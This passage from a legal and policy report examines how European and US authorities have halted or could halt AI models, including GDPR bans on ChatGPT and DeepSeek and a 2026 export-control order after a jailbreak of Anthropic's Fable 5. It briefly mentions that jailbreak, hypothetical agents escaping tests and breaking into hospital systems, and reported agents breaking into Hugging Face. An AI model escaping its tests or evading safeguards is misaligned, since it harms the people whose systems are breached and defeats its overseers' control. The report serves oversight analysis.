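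The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests how long a developer might contest a case before being fined. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, a few months after the law began to apply to the largest platforms, but did not fine the company until December 2025. This timeline is a poor guide to what the Commission could do in an emergency, because it could request a model's withdrawal without first imposing a fine.

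Political pressure could also slow the Commission. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Withdrawing a leading American model would probably provoke a much stronger reaction, and hospitals, banks and other businesses that depended on the model would object too.

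More than four months passed between the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's answers of 24 November. That is slow, but the Commission was investigating an attack that had already ended, and how far the law covers testing is disputed. The Commission has not yet had to decide publicly what to do about a released model that an insider says is about to cause a catastrophe.

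## Have European authorities stopped AI products under other laws?

Yes, and some authorities acted within days. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT there in 2023 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. In 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) got X and Meta to stop using Europeans' posts to train AI models. These authorities were protecting personal data, so they did not have to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

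Their powers come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority impose a temporary or definitive limit on the processing of personal data, including a ban. Processing means almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, even storing it. A chatbot has to process its users' accounts and conversations, so an order that covers only personal data can shut down the whole service.

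| Case | Legal basis | Trigger | Time to the halt | What stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | GDPR Article 58(2)(f), temporary order | Data leak on 20 March | 10 days | The service in Italy | Service returned after about four weeks |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | GDPR Article 58(2)(f), definitive order | The companies' claim that EU law did not apply to them | Same day, and 2 days after the Garante's questions | The chatbot service in Italy | Ban still in force in March 2026 |
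| Grok's training data, Ireland, 2024 | Section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 | X's use of EU posts from 7 May | 93 days, but the same day as the court application | Use of those posts for training | X made the halt permanent |
| Meta's training data, Ireland, 2024 | None: Meta agreed to a request | A plan that Meta disclosed in March | About 3 months, but 12 days before the planned start | Training on EU users' public posts | Training began on 27 May 2025 under a revised plan |
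| Grok's images, EU, 2026 | Digital Services Act | Sexualized images of real people | No order by 3 December | Nothing, though X restricted Grok itself | Investigation still open |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT leaked users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante learned of the leak from the press and opened a case on its own initiative. Its complaints soon widened to include the false information ChatGPT gave out about people and the lack of a filter to keep out children under 13, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

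The Garante's president signed an urgent order on 30 March without waiting for the other members, who ratified it on 8 April. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to respond. OpenAI then blocked access for users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante listed nine measures and agreed to suspend its order once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, which were due by 30 April. Its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required OpenAI, among other things, to explain how it used personal data in training, let people object to that use, and ask users their age. OpenAI met the conditions for restoring the service, and ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April. Apart from the age checks, the conditions did not address what the model might help someone do.

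In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. A Rome court annulled that decision on 18 March 2026. The deciding issue in the judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), was which country's authority had the right to decide the case.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's authority recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian penalty case was pending. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland. PPC Land notes that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

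The ruling did not annul the 2023 halt, which OpenAI was not challenging in that case. The judge accepted that the Garante had legitimately opened the penalty case before Ireland took over, which suggests that the Garante was entitled to act in 2023. But to repeat the order against OpenAI today, Italy would have to work through the Irish authority or use the urgency procedure in Article 66 of the GDPR, which allows a national authority to impose measures on its own territory for up to three months.

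### The order against DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Garante gave the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek 20 days to answer questions about their use of personal data. They replied in two days, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). They said they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this reply entirely unsatisfactory and blocked their processing of Italian users' data the same day, 30 January, according to its press release, Garante (2025).

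This order was tougher than the one against ChatGPT. According to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, it was definitive from the start, so it did not depend on a further decision at the end of an investigation. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) declared the processing unlawful and warned of criminal penalties and GDPR fines for ignoring the order. The fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

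The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The ban covers what the two companies do with Italians' data, but not the copies of DeepSeek's open weights that people in Italy run themselves.

The Garante could act this quickly partly because the legal question was simple. The Garante did not need to test the model or predict how criminals might use it. A company that answers questions seriously, as OpenAI did in 2023, gives an authority more to consider and a reason to negotiate.

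### Ireland's case over Grok

X began processing public posts by its European users on 7 May 2024 to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to the High Court in August. It used section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it seek a court order when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X halts data processing for AI model* (2024).

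The judge did not have to decide the case. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) reports that X agreed on 8 August to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September, X made the promise permanent and the court struck out the case. X gave the promise as an undertaking to the court, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), so breaking it could put the company in contempt.

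This was the first time a lead authority in the EU had taken such action, according to the Data Protection Commission (2024). The hearing produced a result almost at once, but X had already been able to use the posts for about three months. Grok stayed online throughout. The agreement took away some of its training data but left X free to train it on other material.

### Meta's pause

Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults in Europe. The DPC found several problems with the plan, according to its *DPC statement on Meta AI*. Meanwhile, Meta announced that its new privacy policy would take effect on 26 June. Philstar (2024) reported that the campaign group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries and asked them to stop the policy before that date.

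Meta met the DPC on 13 June and postponed the training. It also had no new date for launching its AI applications in Europe, according to the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024). Pressure over training data had therefore also delayed a product. No authority had issued an order, and Meta said it was "disappointed by the request", according to Scottish Legal News' *Meta delays AI training roll-out in Europe following Irish regulator intervention*.

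The pause lasted more than 11 months. In that time, the DPC requested an opinion on AI models from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Meta gave users clearer notices and an easier way to object, and added safeguards such as removing identifying details from the data. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the final plan bore little resemblance to the original.

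A German consumer group still sought an injunction to stop Meta's AI training, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Four days later, Hamburg's data-protection authority dropped its own plan for urgent action, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position, and Meta began training (CR-online). The DPC asked Meta for a report that October on how well the safeguards were working, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025).

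Meta's case comes closest to what an employee warning of a coming release would want, because the company halted its plan before carrying it out. But Meta had told the regulator three months ahead and had announced a date. A data-protection authority may get no such notice of a new model, in which case an insider could provide it.

### The Digital Services Act and Grok's images

Article 70 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, explicitly lets the European Commission order interim measures against very large online platforms and search engines when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to their users. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As under the AI Act's procedural rules, the Commission needs a prima facie finding of infringement, but under the DSA it must also have a case under way. The measures last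 for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew.

A threat to use this power has worked before. In April 2024, the Commission told TikTok it intended to suspend a scheme that paid people to watch videos. TikTok suspended the scheme in the EU two days later and later made a binding commitment not to bring it back.

Grok has been a harder case for European authorities. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could use Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse this way. After public criticism, X said it would stop Grok from producing such material, according to Digital Trends' *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk’s promises* (2026).

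The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026. An official told reporters that X's fixes had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In a press release reproduced by IT-Online, the Commission said it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments" to the service.

More than ten months later, on 3 December, the investigation still had no outcome, and the Commission had announced no interim measures. X's decision to restrict Grok may have weakened the case for urgency. The Commission may also be acting cautiously. It says its decisions must stand up in court and that it wants better services more than fines, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The article reports 20 preliminary findings under the DSA but fines against only three companies. One of them, X, is challenging its €120 million fine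 in court with the US Justice Department's support, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

The investigation concerns a duty that applies before release. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. She argues they should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. An employee with the minutes of the launch meeting could show whether X had considered the risks at all.

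### What an insider would have to show

As far as is publicly known, none of these cases began with an insider's report. One could have, and the EU's Whistleblower Directive covers reports about breaches of data-protection law.

To get a data-protection authority to act, an insider must show that the company is mishandling information about identifiable people. A test in which a model helps design a pathogen does not show this. The insider would also need evidence of a data violation, such as the company training the same model on patients' medical records without a legal basis. The authority could then limit the processing, and the dangerous model might go offline in that country along with the rest of the service.

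The halt might not last. Once the company fixed the data problem, it could ask the authority to lift the halt, even if the model still gave the same help with pathogens. If the authority refused because it was worried about weapons, it would risk losing in court for using its power for the wrong purpose.

The European Data Protection Board accepted in a December 2024 opinion that an authority could even order a developer to erase a model if its training data was unlawful and erasure was proportionate. An insider would need to prove what was in the training data and that lesser measures, such as deleting part of the dataset, would not solve the problem. No European authority is publicly known to have ordered the erasure of a frontier model.

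Loss of control is easier to connect to personal data. Suppose an agent escapes from a test, breaks into a European hospital's computers and copies patient files. The insider could use logs to show the authority which files the agent opened, when the developer found out and whether it told anyone. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data secure and, in most cases, to report a breach to the authority within 72 hours.

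The developer might argue that it never chose to process the files, or that EU law does not apply to a test run in California. Even if the authority won, its order would have to concern personal data. The authority could stop the developer from using the stolen files or from running tests that expose real people's information. If the agent had shut down a power station without processing anyone's personal data, the authority would have no basis for an order under the GDPR.

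The DSA covers a wider range of dangers, since the risks that very large platforms must assess include threats to public security and public health. A chatbot that gave users working instructions for a weapon could fall within those duties. The insider would have to show that the chatbot is part of a very large service and that the company failed to assess or reduce the danger. The Commission can order interim measures only if there is also an urgent risk of serious damage to the service's users. It could argue that an attack on the public would injure users too, but it has not publicly tested that reading. An agent that escapes during an internal test has no users, and the Commission would have nothing to suspend under the DSA unless the company had also built the agent into a very large platform or search engine.

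## How did the US government take two Anthropic models offline in June 2026?

The government used export-control law. Like the privacy law that Italy used against ChatGPT, this law exists for a purpose other than AI safety. On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The department did not need a judge's approval or a finding that Anthropic had broken the law. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards and made promises about future releases.

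### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

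Reports conflict on whether the government supported the release of Fable 5. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who told Reuters that officials had helped test the model and approved its deployment. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, relaying an Axios report, says the administration had already tried and failed to prevent the release. Both accounts could be true if different officials were involved.

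Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon gave this account to Fortune (2026). Other technology executives warned the administration too, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

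Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model, an unnamed official told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

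White House adviser David Sacks gave the government's version in a post on X (Fortune, 2026). He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had then reluctantly imposed the controls.

The formal letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the 90 minutes had run out. Fable 5 stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours later. Willison recorded the time with a script that sent the model a message about once a minute (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

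### The letter and the law behind it

Export-control law requires companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS usually controls an item by adding it to a public list. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule adding the weights of advanced AI models to the list, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

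BIS can also notify a single company by letter that particular exports now need a licence. This is known as an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to consult the public first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign national in the world, which Just Security calls unprecedented in breadth.

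Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. He told Amodei to apply for a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide", or to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes a copy that Bloomberg obtained.

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*:

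- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

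Neither provision requires the company to have done anything wrong. Unlike under SB 53, a danger of the kind the law describes can be enough.

The second provision is a poor match for such a broad order. It concerns the intelligence services of particular countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their nationality or occupation. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but they know of no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses he feared.

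The process was quick partly because few people had to agree. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

Four House members from both parties had already questioned whether that was lawful. Section 4817 includes an interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. They also asked which experts had evaluated the models and whether the department had tested competing models in the same way.

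### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The order's biggest legal weakness is that letting someone in Paris use Fable 5 may not be an export, because only text passes between the user and the server.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US counts as exporting it to that person's country, so the government does not always have to show that something crossed a border. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, but someone on a temporary work visa usually is. If model weights are controlled, an AI company in San Francisco might need a licence to let an Indian engineer on a work visa open them.

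Whether the rule covers Anthropic's customers depends on what the government was controlling. Rozenshtein (2026) considers three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

Export law applies most easily to the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. A control on weights alone would affect foreign employees who work with the weights directly, but not people who use Fable 5 through an app, because they never receive the weights.

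The government could instead treat the model's answers as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so instructions for operating a controlled cyberattack tool might qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, and he did not identify any dangerous category of answer or any controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

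The broadest possibility is that any use of the model counts as an export, but this would conflict with BIS's past position on similar services. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

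The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The government could argue that if access lets a rival extract the technology, giving access is much like handing the technology over.

According to Harvard Law Review, this probably would not work, because the EAR treats ordinary software differently. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code, which people can read. It would be odd if the mere possibility of distillation triggered the rule when the possibility of reconstructing source code does not.

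I think the critics have the better argument about ordinary customers. The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees, who could handle the model weights, than for the millions of people who only typed questions. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a US customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but no ruling appears to be public.

Export law is less useful once a developer has published a model's weights. The EAR generally exempts software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review suggests that even Anthropic might have invoked this exemption, and the argument would be much stronger for weights that anyone can download.

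### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order gave it no time to build one.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have solved the problem, because a French tourist in Texas counted as a foreign person and an American living in Paris did not. Many people also use Anthropic's models indirectly, through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that an automated tool could send a foreign contractor's request to the model even if the contractor had no account with Anthropic. Because criminal penalties were possible, the company had good reason not to guess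 which users were foreign persons.

A similar letter might not take every model offline. A developer that sold a specialist model to a few dozen companies, and had already checked every user's citizenship, could keep serving Americans. But a ban on foreigners would probably force a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users to shut down, at least until its developer could check users' nationality.

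The order also applied to internal use because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A researcher without US citizenship or permanent residence could not work with either model until BIS granted a licence or changed the order. Rozenshtein points out that this could have shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

But the order only partly halted work inside Anthropic. American employees could still use the models for research, and the company could still train new ones. A similar order's effect on another developer would depend heavily on how many foreign nationals worked there.

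### How serious was the jailbreak?

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. The two concerns are connected, since a hostile service could use a jailbreak to get hacking help that Fable 5 would normally refuse. Kessler later denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, does that kind of assessment.

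Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence and had not set out its case in writing, which made it hard to know what would satisfy officials.

The company then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write code to exploit the single vulnerability. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

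If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, and taking Fable 5 offline did little to stop them. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. The government could also argue that a minor jailbreak was a sign that a worse one might follow. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. As of 30 June, though, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of those abilities. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of this jailbreak is more convincing.

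Anthropic's history with the administration makes the government's motives harder to judge. In February, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security notes that some observers suspected the government was targeting the company again. Business Recorder, citing The Information, reported that the administration was unlikely to restrict other developers in the same way. None of this proves that the security concern was a pretext, but written reasons and a common test for all developers would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

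### Amazon's warning was not an insider report

Amazon found the jailbreak by testing a model already on the market, so it did not need access to Anthropic's internal records. Its chief executive could also reach the Treasury Secretary within a day, which few employees could do. An employee may lose their job for speaking up, whereas Anthropic would struggle to cut ties with Amazon because Amazon supplies its computing power.

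Unlike Amazon, an employee might know about an alarming test result weeks before a release. BIS could act on that information before the public had access to the model, because a licence requirement applies to future exports. A developer that received such a letter before a worldwide release would have to delay the release, limit it to people it could verify as American, or get a licence.

The employee would not need to identify a broken law for BIS to act, but the kind of danger would matter. Export control is well suited to evidence that foreign hackers could use a model to attack power stations. BIS would have a weaker legal case if the evidence showed that a model deceives its American developers, unless the employee could explain why foreign access makes the danger worse. BIS might act anyway, since it read its powers broadly in June.

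### How Anthropic got the controls lifted

Anthropic began talks with the government immediately. Its technical staff met officials almost every day at first, a person close to the company told Reuters, and visited the Commerce Department on 15 June. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick and other senior officials, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited by Fortune (2026).

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests and answers. The company says that in more than 99% of cases, it stops the technique Amazon reported. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

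Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for limited use of Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A second letter on 30 June ended the controls.

| Lutnick's letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Anthropic's foreign employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person | Licence needed for any foreign person | Licence needed for both models |
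| 26 June | No licence needed for organizations on an approved list and their foreign employees | No change | No licence needed for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The first step lifted the controls on Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, but kept them on the model with more safeguards. This makes some sense, because the government could check a short list of Mythos 5 users but not the general public. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

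In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments Anthropic had made: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

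Anthropic's public list of promises is more specific. Before broadly releasing a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will give the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. It will also assign staff to work alongside government testers and provide computing power for joint research.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after more than 18 days offline. Some users soon complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic said it would try to make the new safeguards block fewer harmless requests.

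The 12 June letter had included instructions for Anthropic to apply for a licence, but Lutnick resolved the dispute by dropping the licence requirement in return for the fix and the promises. The threat of new controls therefore gives the government some influence over Anthropic's future releases.

### The precedent and its use since

Lawyers have most criticized the lack of rules. Spencer Fane points out that the government has published no criteria for reimposing the controls and has not guaranteed Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal. Other developers do not know what would lead to a similar letter. Rozenshtein finds the use of export law plausible, but argues that Congress should set standards and a procedure if the government will be switching frontier models on and off.

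Mayer Brown's lawyers warn that if remote use of a model is an export, BIS could extend the same reasoning beyond AI to other online services that foreigners use, such as security tools that find software flaws. They also see a narrower reading of the order, in which the government was concerned only with the hacking help these two models could provide. BIS could clarify its position by publishing a control that applies to every developer and specifies the technical abilities it considers dangerous.

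Kessler did not promise such a rule at the July hearing, though he expected the government to develop more rules on releases. Asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer makes it harder to see government requests as purely voluntary, including the one about GPT-5.6, which OpenAI accepted while Fable 5 was still offline.

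Relations with Anthropic have since improved. Lutnick said in September that the administration trusted the company, which had "done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

No second order of this kind against an AI developer appears to be public, even after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But BIS does not publish "is informed" letters, and the Anthropic letter became known because the company announced it and the press obtained copies. The sudden loss of another popular model would be hard to hide, but a letter restricting foreign employees' access to an unreleased model could stay secret for much longer.

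## Which other federal agencies could order a halt?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could ask a court to stop a release, and two emergency laws might let the President order a halt without going to court first. Nobody is publicly known to have used these powers to halt a frontier model. The FTC would need to find an unfair or deceptive business practice, and Congress wrote the emergency laws to address shortages and foreign threats.

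| Body or law | Strongest order | Trigger | Use on frontier models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | A court injunction, or its own order after a hearing | An unfair or deceptive practice | Investigation open, no halt |
| Defense Production Act | A presidential direction on how companies use materials, services or facilities | A need of national defence | A reporting duty, since revoked |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A presidential ban on transactions that involve a foreign interest | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad | No known halt |
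| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | None | Tests by agreement |
| Super Intelligence Force | None known | None known | An instruction to report incidents |

### The FTC and section 5

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Because both tests cover likely effects, the FTC can act before anyone has come to harm.

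The FTC can hold a hearing before an administrative judge and then issue its own cease-and-desist order, but this often takes more than a year. Under Section 13(b), it can act much faster by asking a federal judge for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The judge considers the FTC's chance of winning and the interests on both sides. Courts often grant the FTC temporary orders against scams within days.

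The words "about to violate" in section 13(b) could help an employee who warns of a coming release, but they make the section a poor tool for punishing old conduct. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out a case about conduct that had ended years earlier, because the FTC had not shown that the company was about to break the law again. If the FTC sued over an escape from a test last summer, the developer could likewise argue that it was not about to break the law again. An insider who knew that the company had scheduled another test with the same safeguards missing could help the FTC answer that argument.

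In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) does not authorize orders to pay back money. A lower court had used it to order a payday lender to hand over about $1.27 billion. The FTC lost one of its main tools under that section and must now use slower procedures to get refunds for consumers. It can still seek injunctions, so the decision did little to weaken its ability to obtain a halt.

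A first violation of section 5 usually carries no civil penalty. The FTC can seek penalties if a company breaks an existing FTC order or certain FTC rules. They can exceed $50,000 per violation, and each day of disobedience can count as a separate violation.

### Orders to delete models

The FTC has made companies destroy AI models. In 2021, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete any algorithms it had built with data collected unlawfully from children. Both cases concerned how the company obtained its data. An employee who knows that a frontier model's training data was obtained through similar deception could give the FTC grounds to seek the model's deletion, even if the model is safe.

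The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to a case about safety. Rite Aid's facial-recognition system had wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the company had failed to take reasonable precautions. Rite Aid agreed to stop using such systems for security purposes for five years and to delete the images and the models it had developed from them.

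The FTC's settlement with Rite Aid shows that the agency can get a company to stop using an AI system because of the harm it does. But Rite Aid had used its system in hundreds of shops, which gave the FTC plenty of evidence of actual harm. An unreleased model has no such history. And because Rite Aid settled, no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed the ban without the company's consent.

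The current FTC may be less willing to go this far. In December 2025, it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. The agency concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation, and an FTC official objected to condemning a technology merely because someone might misuse it. A developer could use similar reasoning to defend a model that might help a terrorist.

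### How an employee's evidence could support a case

Suppose a developer's website says independent experts tested its new model and found it gives no meaningful help with cyberattacks. An employee has the experts' actual report, which describes the model breaking into several well-defended test networks, and sends it to the FTC. Because the FTC is a federal authority, SB 53 protects this disclosure if the sender is a covered employee and reasonably believes the model poses a catastrophic danger.

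The FTC would have to show that the company made the claim, that the claim is likely to mislead, and that it matters to customers. The website proves the first point, and the experts' report is strong evidence of the second. Courts generally presume the third when a company makes an express claim, and a business choosing an AI model would care whether it helps hackers. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

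A vaguer statement, such as "We take safety seriously," would be harder to challenge because it is too general to test. A company could also defend a claim such as "our most thoroughly tested model" if it had run more tests than before, even if the model had failed them.

The FTC would probably win an order against the false claim, but the company could correct its website in an afternoon and still release the model on schedule. The correction would stop customers from being misled about the danger, but it would not protect people attacked with the model's help.

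The FTC would have a better chance of delaying the release if it added a claim of unfairness. It could argue that releasing a model with these hacking abilities and weak safeguards is likely to injure many people, that they cannot avoid the injury because they don't choose who uses the model, and that a short delay would do little harm by comparison. The company would reply that the victims of a cyberattack are not its consumers. The FTC could answer by citing its data-security cases, such as the one against the credit bureau Equifax over a breach that exposed the data of about 147 million people, many of whom had never chosen to deal with the company.

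The hardest question would be whether the benefits outweigh the danger. The company could call customers as witnesses who use its models for medical research or to repair software flaws. Employees who had seen the safeguards fail could explain how likely misuse was, which would help a judge far more than a general warning about AI.

The FTC would also have to specify exactly what the company must do. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court overturned an order that required a medical laboratory to have a reasonable data-security programme, because the order did not make clear what the laboratory had to do. An order to make a model "safe" would probably fail for the same reason. The FTC could instead ask the judge to forbid the release until the outside experts had repeated a named test and the company had published the results.

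### The investigation of 2026

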